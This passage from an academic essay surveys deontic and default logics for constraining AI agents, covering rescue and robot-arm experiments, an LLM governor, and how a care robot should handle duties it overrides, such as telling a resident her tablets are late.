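The 2024 proposal did not include an evaluation. Dargasz (2025) built a prototype for a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The prototype separates two kinds of obligation. A moral constraint, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge, rules out particular moves, so a shield can enforce it. A moral task, such as rescuing someone, takes many moves. An agent could keep delaying a rescue until the person drowned, even if no single delay made the rescue impossible. Dargasz therefore uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to carry out rescues.

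The distinction also applies to the care robot, for which keeping the medicine cabinet locked is mostly a constraint, while helping Ben and delivering Ada's tablets are tasks. But the bridge world has nothing like the promise to Ada. Delivering the package is the agent's ordinary goal, and no default supports it. When the agent interrupts the delivery to rescue someone, it defeats no duty, so the theory gives it no reason to tell the recipient that the package will be late.

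In the experiments, a program with fixed rules acts as the moral judge. An untrained agent ignores a drowning person and continues its delivery. The judge objects, and the agent adds a default that makes a person's drowning a reason to rescue them. It can learn a priority between two defaults in the same way. Dargasz tested the agent in worlds with random events and in a larger world, and compared it with an agent trained on separate rewards for moral and practical goals. Dargasz reports that the agent learned the reasons and acted on them, but that the architecture and the implementation have limitations.

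This is good evidence that the parts can work together, but weaker evidence that an agent could learn its norms from people. Nurses may disagree about a ranking, change their minds, or object to a robot's action without being able to state their reason as a rule.

Dargasz suggests that an agent which pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, because the agent endangers one person to save another and may lose both. Horty's logic doesn't settle this, since it works equally well with the opposite ranking of reasons. The fixed ranking also doesn't reflect how likely each person is to drown. Dargasz suggests that future work could rank reasons by expected outcomes.

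### Weights in place of a ranking

Graff's dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons*, which Utrecht University accepted in March 2026, changes Horty's logic itself. In Graff's "numeric default logic", both statements and defaults have numerical values, so several weak reasons can together outweigh a strong one. Horty's ranking of single defaults does not allow this. A factor that weakens a reason multiplies the reason's weight by a number below 1, and a factor that excludes a reason multiplies its weight by 0. Ada's fast would therefore reduce the promise's weight to 0, while Ben's fall would leave it unchanged.

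The care robot needs a rule that two acts exclude each other, which an early version of the system could not state. A designer would instead have to add a separate reason against delivering whenever someone had fallen, as in defeasible deontic logic.

Graff also sketches how a program could learn the weights by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, so that the designer would not have to choose them. A nurse could still read the rules, but she would find it harder to dispute a learned weight of 0.37 than a statement that falls take priority over deliveries.

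In the dissertation, Graff argues that AI systems lack the uncodified skill of seeing which features of a situation matter morally, so we cannot trust them to respond properly across a wide range of cases, though they may do so in limited domains. The bridge experiments do not answer this objection, because the agent relies on labels in the environment to identify that someone is drowning, which is the kind of thing Graff doubts a machine can reliably notice for itself.

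### Supervisors that use defeasible deontic logic

Baum and colleagues contrast their proposal with the "normative supervisor" of Neufeld and colleagues, which also filters a reinforcement learner's actions but takes its norms from a predefined norm base. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses defeasible deontic logic with regulative norms, which specify what ought to be done, and constitutive norms, which specify what counts as what. A constitutive norm for the care robot might be that lying on the floor counts as having fallen, which connects what its sensors can detect with the terms in its duties.

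The theorem prover SPINdle takes the facts and rules and labels each simple statement as provable or not provable, both as a fact and as an obligation. The logic is fast enough that the prover can be run repeatedly while an agent is acting. But the labels don't include the proofs, so an agent that received only the labels from the supervisor could not tell whether Ada's claim had been defeated or had never existed.

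Researchers have also used deontic logic to penalize a learning agent for breaking norms instead of blocking its actions. The agent may still break a norm if the gain outweighs the penalty. An experiment with a robot arm gives some idea of how much difference this makes.

### A robot arm under encoded laws

Waldner and colleagues use a simulated arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid towards the cell opposite its starting point. They wrote and ranked about a dozen rules for it. The rules ban the cube from the centre cell, but a green sign lifts the ban. A yellow sign requires the cube to visit a yellow cell first, as a checkpoint. If the cube gets there without crossing the centre, the sign turns green. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

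The arm has no direct access to the cube's position. A learned model uses a camera image to predict the result of each possible push, and other programs estimate the cube's position and the sign's colour from the model's output. These estimates are the facts the rules apply to. The arm carries out one push and then plans again.

Waldner and colleagues ran three versions of the agent on eight tasks, with 50 variations of each:

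| Agent | What it does with a forbidden push | Reached the goal | Kept the cube out of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Realistic" | ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| "Deviant" | counts it as a cost worth half a cell of progress | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| "Social" | discards it | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The last column covers only the rule about the centre cell. In the main evaluation, the social agent complied in 64.7% of its runs. It reached the goal less often, partly because each violation turned the sign red and stopped the agent.

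Compliance was only about 65%, although a filter should in principle allow no violations. Most of the failures came from perception. When the researchers gave the same planner the cube's true position, it complied 93% of the time. A safety margin around the cube raised the social agent's compliance to 88.7%, and it also reached the goal more often. The logic took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push.

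Perception errors also affected the compensatory duty to leave the centre cell. The social agent derived this duty 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. Because a compensatory duty depends on a failure, a robot can apply it reliably only if it can reliably detect that failure. A care robot with similar errors might deliver Ada's tablets, fail to register the delivery, and tell her that they were not coming.

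The definition of compliance mattered almost as much as perception. The social agent kept the centre of the cube out of the forbidden cell in 94.8% of runs, but kept the whole cube out in only 65.5%. The encoded rule does not specify which of these the law requires. The nursing home would face similar questions, such as whether tablets left on Ada's bedside table while she is asleep count as delivered.

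Another experiment changed the rules during a run. At the third step, the researchers turned the sign white and added a rule that a white sign obliges the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 112 of these it had entered with permission. The ban on the centre came back into force and put the cube in violation although it had done nothing wrong. The compensatory duty helped, and in 114 of the 152 runs the cube was back in a legal cell by the next step. A nurse's arrival could put the care robot in a similar position. If Ada's deadline has already passed when the duty to deliver returns, the robot is immediately in breach, and anyone reviewing the afternoon should not treat this as neglect.

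The red sign works through a deliberately unresolved conflict. One rule requires the cube to be in the centre and another forbids it, and neither is stronger, so the logic yields a weak permission for each option. A further rule says that when both permissions hold, the arm must not move. This is a sensible emergency stop for a robot arm, but in a nursing home the same rule would leave Ben and Cal on the floor whenever the robot had equally strong duties to both.

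The system records every verdict with the rule and the facts behind it. The researchers used this record to separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. A similar record would help an engineer investigate Ada's complaint if it also included the rules that applied but were overridden.

### Five rescue agents and an assigned victim

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues test what happens to an assigned task when other people need help. Each of their 1,000 scenarios has five victims and five 4-by-4-cell hazard zones on a 20-by-20-cell grid. The user assigns the agent one victim. The agent can carry two people and has to reach each victim within 45 time units.

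The five agents use the same planner but differ in when they may change the plan. An agent that makes detours looks for other victims within five cells and goes to one if this improves its score. The only explicit norm is to stay out of hazard zones. In one condition entering a hazard cell takes extra time, and in the other it does not. The second condition gives a clearer picture of what the norm itself costs:

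| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Checks that the assigned rescue remains possible | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The last two agents differ mainly in the check, although the dutiful agent is also limited to one detour per mission. The dutiful agent rescued the assigned victim about 30 percentage points more often than the utilitarian-deontic agent. It also rescued more people on average (1.54 against 1.36).

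After picking up another victim, all three agents that make detours put the assigned victim back on their task lists if that person still needs rescuing, so the gap does not measure the benefit of resuming a displaced duty. The utilitarian-deontic agent goes back to its commitment, but often too late. The logics have the same limitation. Reinstatement restores O(deliver) when a nurse reaches Ben, but if she arrives at half past twelve, Ada has still missed her noon tablets. To protect a commitment with a deadline, an agent has to consider it before making a detour, as the dutiful agent does.

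The dutiful agent would still make the wrong choice in the nursing home. Helping Ben would make it miss Ada's deadline, so it would leave him on the floor and deliver the tablets. Because the check works as a veto, the assigned task outranks every other rescue, however urgent. That may be acceptable when all the victims are in equal danger and the user has chosen one of them. An agent that must sometimes break its commitment needs a ranking of its obligations and a rule for what to do after breaking one.

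The hazard norm overrides the assigned task. The amoral agent saved every assigned victim when hazards took no extra time, while the deontic and dutiful agents lost almost a fifth of them. The hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, so many of the lost victims may have been inside one. None of the repair rules has the agent inform the user or call for someone allowed to enter the zone.

When hazards did take extra time, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, while the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81%. Obeying the norm helped with the task in this condition because the dangerous route was also the slow one. If Muñoz-Avila and colleagues had tested only this condition, obeying norms might have seemed to have no drawback.

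### What small test worlds leave open

With two defaults and a clear ranking, Hansen's method and even possibilistic logic would also send the agent to the drowning person, so success on the bridge is no evidence that Horty's logic is better than its rivals. The methods give different answers only when a third norm is involved, as in the party puzzle or the fire near Ada's room. A test comparing the logics would need cases like these.

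A small world also has few facts, and its designer knows in advance which ones matter. On the bridge, for example, nobody obtains a promise by deceit or releases the agent from one. The experiments therefore cannot show how often a norm base of realistic size would lack a needed exception, or how often two sensible norms would interact badly.

The performance measures have a similar gap. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues measure completed tasks, rescued victims, norm violations and time. An agent that told the user the assigned victim was lost would score no better on any of these, and would score worse if sending the message took time. Since nobody in these worlds waits for a message or has to make other arrangements, the results show little about whether an agent treats people well after letting them down.

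### Checking and testing language models

Many current agents run on large language models, which have no separate norm base to inspect. A deontic logic can instead serve as an external check on such an agent. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "governor" that surrounds an existing agent. A moral module uses Horty's logic to determine which types of action are permissible. The agent chooses a particular action, and a guard blocks it if it belongs to none of those types.

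An imaginary therapy assistant illustrates the design, though the example is not meant to recommend such a product. The assistant starts with one default to protect private data and a stronger one to follow the patient's stated wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the module permits only protecting it, and the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module then adds a default to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy default.

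Next, the patient sends the same message with a plea not to intervene. The module has no ranking between the duty to report and the patient's wish, so it permits either action and leaves the choice to the language model. The bridge agent would choose at random here and the robot arm would stop, but GRACE relies on the judgement of the agent it is supposed to govern. The model may be able to estimate how serious the danger is, which the rules cannot do, but it is also the part of the system least open to inspection, and it is left to decide the hardest moral question in the example.

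Jahn and colleagues stress that a stronger reason can override a weaker one without eliminating it. Their rules apply to each piece of data separately, so a duty to disclose where the patient is would leave in place the duty to keep quiet about the patient's family. The guard's test is too weak to enforce both duties because it only requires an action to fit *some* permissible type. That works when the types are alternatives, but an assistant that had to both report the danger and protect the family's privacy could pass by doing only one. None of the three defaults requires the assistant to tell the patient afterwards that it has broken a confidence, though a designer could add one that does.

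These cases are worked examples. Jahn and colleagues mention two small implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models, and are developing a complete version. They plan to measure how much the governor reduces performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and how well the system learns from real human overseers.

They also expect the governor to provide justifications. Graff argues that it is misleading to explain an AI system's outputs by its own motivating reasons, because no leading account of such reasons applies to AI. This objection need not apply to a record that one stored default outranked another, which describes rules and makes no claim about motives. But when the module leaves a choice to the language model, there is no such record of why the model chose as it did.

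Designers could also use a language model to translate a handbook into norms for a logic to apply, but the model might mistake ordinary sentences for obligations. *Deontological Keyword Bias* tested whether models could identify sentences that express obligations, using 445 examples from each dataset. GPT-4o classified 2% of everyday sentences that expressed no obligation as obligations, and 98% when the researchers added words such as "must" or "should". The added words affected people less. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating for such sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

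The opposite error also occurred. In a dataset of sentences about duties, GPT-4o recognised only 6% of those without such a word as expressing an obligation. A model with this bias might turn "residents should try the soup" into a duty and overlook "the medicine cabinet stays locked". The logic would then produce valid conclusions from the wrong norms. Giving the models worked examples with explicit reasoning reduced the bias. The study used models available in May 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. It tested whether models recognise obligations, not whether they can resolve conflicts between them.

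A norm base could be used to test that further ability. The care robot's four norms and their ranking determine an answer to each of the five questions about Ben and Ada, and changing one fact, such as whether a nurse has reached Ben, changes some answers but not others. *Discursive Input/Output Logic* (Farjami 2020) investigates the use of theorem provers in normative reasoning, and such provers could compute the expected answers for many of these variations. Testers could then add or remove words like "must" without changing the norms, to find out whether a model's answers depended on the norms or on the wording.

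The choice of logic would affect which answers a test marks as correct. In the party puzzle, for instance, marking either Hansen's or Horty's answer wrong would mean taking a side in a dispute between logicians. It would be fairer to start with cases on which the main methods agree, and to use the disputed cases separately to show which method a model's answers resemble.

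## How to derive the duties that an override leaves behind

Unlike the rescue agents, a care robot needs rules for what to do after it lets someone down. When it goes to Ben, it should at least tell Ada that her tablets are late, and perhaps apologise or bring them afterwards. A designer could attach these duties to any of three triggers:

| Trigger | Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | O(deliver) ∧ ¬deliver → tell | The robot ought to have delivered, all things considered, and did not |
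| Pro tanto | PT(deliver) ∧ ¬deliver → tell | A duty to deliver applied, even if a stronger one outweighed it |
| Bare fact | ¬deliver → tell | The tablets did not arrive, for whatever reason |

Three cases show when an agent owes something for not doing what a rule or promise called for. In the first, the robot misses Ada's delivery because it is helping Ben, and it owes her something. In the second, a guest eats asparagus with her fingers, as an exception to the rule against eating with fingers requires, and she owes her host no apology. In the third, a resident tricks the robot into promising him Ada's tablets, and the robot does not hand them over. It owes him nothing because the promise never bound it.

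| Case | Does the agent owe anything? | Violation | Pro tanto | Bare fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise outweighed by a rescue | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Asparagus eaten with fingers | no | no | no | yes |
| Promise obtained by deceit | no | no | no | yes |

### Too much and too little

A duty to make up for a violation applies too widely if it depends only on the conduct, because the same conduct is sometimes permitted. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) shows this with an invented privacy act based on Australian law. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses an illegal collector who destroys the information before accessing it. If the second provision were written as "if you have collected it, destroy it", an agency with a court order would have to destroy information the court had authorised it to collect. Governatori therefore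 makes the duty to destroy depend on a violation.

That is right for the privacy act, but the violation trigger yields too few duties when a rescue outweighs a promise. It also fails in an example from Pietroski's *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory* (1993). Manny promises to fix a broken school bus by the next day, although he knows nothing about engines. If "ought" implies "can", he never had an all-things-considered obligation to fix it, so he violated none. Yet he may have to apologise or pay for the repairs. On Pietroski's account, a prima facie obligation arises as soon as the condition of a moral generalisation holds, whether or not the agent can comply. Manny promised, so the pro tanto trigger applies.

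One could reply that Manny was at fault for making a promise he could not keep, and that his other duties follow from that fault. Pietroski answers that the people Manny let down have a complaint because he made the promise to them. That explanation also would not help with Ben and Ada, since the robot's promise was reasonable at the time.

The pro tanto trigger gets all three cases right only if the logic keeps the defeated norm and the facts that activated it. The logic also has to distinguish exceptions from outweighing, for example with a proviso like the one Piazza and Sabatini attach to the rule about fingers.

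For the promise obtained by deceit, the designer has to account for whether the promise was valid. The designer can exclude the promise, as in Horty's theory, or let "promised" cover only valid promises. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, suggest that a valid promise must be intentional, voluntary and knowing, and the tricked robot did not promise knowingly. Other cases are less clear. Pietroski mentions a hostage who promises to come back with a ransom, and doubts that any theory will avoid such difficulties. A person therefore has to judge which promises count. Without that judgement, even the violation trigger can produce a duty that it shouldn't. If the trickster had got the robot to promise to read aloud for an hour, and no other duty stood in the way, the robot would owe him an apology for not reading.

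The robot will often not know about the deceit at the time. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (van der Torre, 2013) presumes a violation in cases of doubt, and a designer could similarly presume that a promise is valid until something shows otherwise. This is reasonable for messages, because an unnecessary one does little harm. It is riskier for compensation, which the robot may not be able to recover from the trickster.

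### Who has the claim

PT(deliver) does not specify who the duty is owed to. If Ada's daughter asked for the promise, the robot made it to the daughter, and a message to Ada alone would not reach the person it promised. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, calls a duty owed to someone in particular a directed duty. In his example, he promises Stephanie that he will help her move house. If he violates that duty, he does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie. Ross, in *What Makes Right Actions Right*, considered replacing "prima facie duty" with "claim", H. A. Prichard's suggestion, because we naturally say that someone we have made a promise to has a claim on us.

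A formal notation for this already exists. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, formalise a contract for a berth in a marina, and label each obligation with the party who has it and the party to whom it is due. With a similar label, the robot's rule becomes:

PT_Ada(deliver) ∧ ¬deliver → tell(Ada)

Da Silva would narrow the trigger further, so that a rightful act leaves a moral "trace" only if it violates a pro tanto duty that does not rest on consequences, the people with the corresponding right belong to a foreseeable class, and what makes the act wrong is not negligible compared with what makes it right. When the robot evacuates a burning corridor and forgets Ada's newspaper, the last condition might remove any trace. A priority ordering cannot express this condition, because it shows that the duty to evacuate is stronger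 but not by how much. The condition seems more plausible for a duty to compensate than for a duty to send a message, which takes almost no effort.

Different residual duties may need different triggers. Helmreich points out in *The Apologetic Stance* that an apology hardly repairs or compensates for the harm, yet a wrongdoer who does not apologise gives the victim grounds for continued resentment, whatever else he does. If an apology admits a wrong, the robot that stood idle owes Ada one, while the robot that helped Ben owes her only an explanation. The violation trigger then suits apologies, and the pro tanto trigger suits messages.

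The bare fact that something was not done can be enough to create a duty. Undelivered tablets have to go back into the cabinet whether the robot was idle, busy with Ben or under no duty at all. The EU's AI Act also contains conditions that do not depend on wrongdoing. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) discusses provisions about a notified body (an organisation that assesses AI systems) that no longer meets the Act's requirements, and notes that no longer meeting them is not the same as having violated its earlier obligation.

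### After the deadline

Whether the robot should still bring the tablets at half past twelve depends on what happens to the duty at noon. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) gives rule templates for several kinds of deadline. In its logic, every obligation (OBL) holds over an interval. Here *t* is the time the duty begins and *max* is the end of time.

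| What happens to the duty | Example | Obligation | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It persists until fulfilled | Pay an invoice within 30 days | OBL pay:[*t*, *max*] | The customer must still pay |
| It lapses | Arrive before dinner | OBL arrive:[*t*, dinner] | Nothing further follows |
| Compensation replaces it | Deliver a wedding cake before the wedding | OBL cake:[*t*, wedding] | The couple need not pay for the cake, and may claim damages |

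A second rule records a violation if the duty is still in force at the deadline, and a third attaches a sanction to the violation. A customer who receives an invoice on day 0 and ignores it is in violation on day 31. She then owes a fine as well as the original sum, because compensation replaces a duty only if the duty lapses, and the duty to pay persists.

Paying on time ends the duty through a defeater, but the template's defeater mistakenly blocks the duty only for the next moment. If a customer pays on day 20, she has no duty on day 21, but the rules derive the duty again on day 22 and a violation on day 31. The marina contract avoids this by blocking the duty at every later moment.

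These templates concern achievement obligations, which the agent has to fulfil once. A maintenance obligation, such as keeping the medicine cabinet locked, has to hold at every moment of its interval. If the robot leaves the cabinet open for five minutes, locking it afterwards complies with the duty from then on but does not make up for the five minutes. The robot is left with a different task, such as checking that nothing is missing.

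For Ada's tablets, the home might have the duty last from nine o'clock, when the robot made its promise, until two, because a later dose would be too close to the evening one. Ben falls at 11:50 and needs the robot until 12:20.

1. From 9:00 to 11:50, the robot ought to deliver.
2. From 11:50 to 12:20, the norm about falls blocks this obligation.
3. At noon, the obligation is not in force, so the rules record no violation.
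4. After 12:20, nothing blocks the obligation, so the robot ought to deliver until 2:00.

The late delivery requires no residual norm, because it fulfils the original duty, which has come back into force. Telling Ada does require one, and since the templates attach sanctions only to violations, the designer has to add a rule that checks for an unfulfilled pro tanto duty at noon.

If a nurse relieves the robot at 11:58, the duty is back in force at noon and the rules record a violation, even if the robot needs five minutes to reach Ada. The rule for violations should therefore also check whether the robot had a fair chance to comply.

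The norm base must store both noon and two o'clock because they have different functions. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) describes a policy framework whose obligations have a start time, a deadline or both. This is enough for a rule that Dr Smith must sign a patient's report within 12 hours of the end of the patient's hospital stay. It would not by itself show that Ada's tablets are due at noon but still worth bringing at one.

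Designers might prefer ordinary temporal logic, with operators for "always" and "eventually", because good checking programs exist for it. Governatori uses a third section of his privacy act to show the danger. It forbids an organisation to collect medical information unless it may collect personal information. In his trial translation, "forbidden" becomes "never happens" and "permitted" becomes "eventually happens". An organisation then collects personal information illegally and destroys it unread:

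1. The organisation has collected personal information, so "eventually collects personal information" is true.
2. The translation uses the same formula to say that the collection is permitted.
3. By the third section, the organisation "eventually collects medical information".

To satisfy the formulas, the organisation must then do something the act forbids. The translation cannot distinguish what an organisation did from what it was allowed to do, so a breach looks like a permitted act. A robot's record must likewise distinguish the missed delivery from the duty that was in force at the time.

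### Further norms or consequences of the old duty

Some would say that logic has little to do with residual duties, because a designer can write them into the norm base like any other norm. Legislators already do this in Article 20 of the AI Act, which requires corrective action when someone has violated another obligation. What people owe after a failure also varies with local custom. One nursing home may send a message and another may send a nurse with a cup of tea, and neither response follows logically from the obligation to deliver.

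Riedener and Schwind defend the opposite view, that residual duties come from the original promise. They argue that every valid promise has a "point", a reason, conveyed by the promisor, to do the act for the other person's sake. If the promise goes unfulfilled, a second-best duty arises exactly when that reason still exists and still favours doing something. For example, Nathan promises his children that he will give up smoking for the sake of his health, then smokes at a party. His health still matters, so he must not smoke again. Melody promises Lynn fidelity but ruins their relationship with a long affair. Her promise no longer has a point, so she does not have to stay celibate after they separate.

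The same approach works when nobody is at fault. Norah has promised to return Oscar's book by Saturday, and Helen takes it from her. If Helen gives it to Oscar on Friday, Norah has nothing left to do, but if Helen returns it to Norah on Sunday, Norah must give it to Oscar then. Norah fails to do what she promised in both cases, and a list of norms would need a separate entry for each. The point of the promise, that Oscar wants his book back, explains both outcomes. Riedener and Schwind quote the legal philosopher John Gardner, who called a secondary obligation "a rational echo of the primary obligation".

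Contract law provides another argument for this side. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's approach to contracts seems to leave people free to perform or pay damages. *Duties and Damages* objects that this leaves no duty at all, because someone who can choose to break a contract could equally claim the choice not to pay. If the norm base contained only "deliver or tell", a robot that ignored Ada all morning and then sent her a message would have done everything required of it.

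Defenders of separate norms can accept that objection, since they can list the duty to deliver as well as the duty to tell. They can also point out that the rival account doesn't explain why Melody still owes Lynn an apology when the point of her promise has gone, so the designer has to write a norm for the apology. The designer doesn't need a norm for every story about a book, because one general norm could require a late delivery whenever a pro tanto duty went unfulfilled and its purpose still holds.

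That general norm partly supports the other side, however, because it works only if the logic keeps the defeated duty and its purpose. Prakken and Sergot tried to build part of the connection into a logic. To prevent new obligations from appearing "for no reason" after a violation, they required any new obligation to regulate the violation of a higher one. Their first system allowed some undesirable inferences, so they tried ranking worlds instead. The principle would still be a useful check on a norm base, since it would flag a norm about telling Ada if the designer had forgotten the norm about delivering.

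They also held that norms for dealing with a violation should respect other norms in force. On one reading of their example, a rule that a murderer should first offer the victim a cigarette conflicts with a general ban on offering cigarettes. The care robot faces a similar conflict, because Ada may deserve an explanation but Ben's fall is private. The robot should tell her that an emergency has delayed her tablets, without mentioning Ben.

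It is best for the logic to trigger the remaining duties and for people to specify most of their content. The main exception is late performance, which a persisting duty can require without a further norm. Deriving a substitute requires more information. Riedener and Schwind describe Ottoline, who promises her bicycle to Bertrand and then to Ludwig. She ought to give it to Bertrand, but may have to offer Ludwig her unicycle if that is the best she can do for him. To reach that conclusion, a program would need to know what Ludwig wanted the bicycle for. Similarly, the care robot's norm base records that Ada should get her tablets by noon, but not what they are for. If it also recorded that they control her pain, the robot could work out that asking a nurse to take them to her would serve the same purpose.
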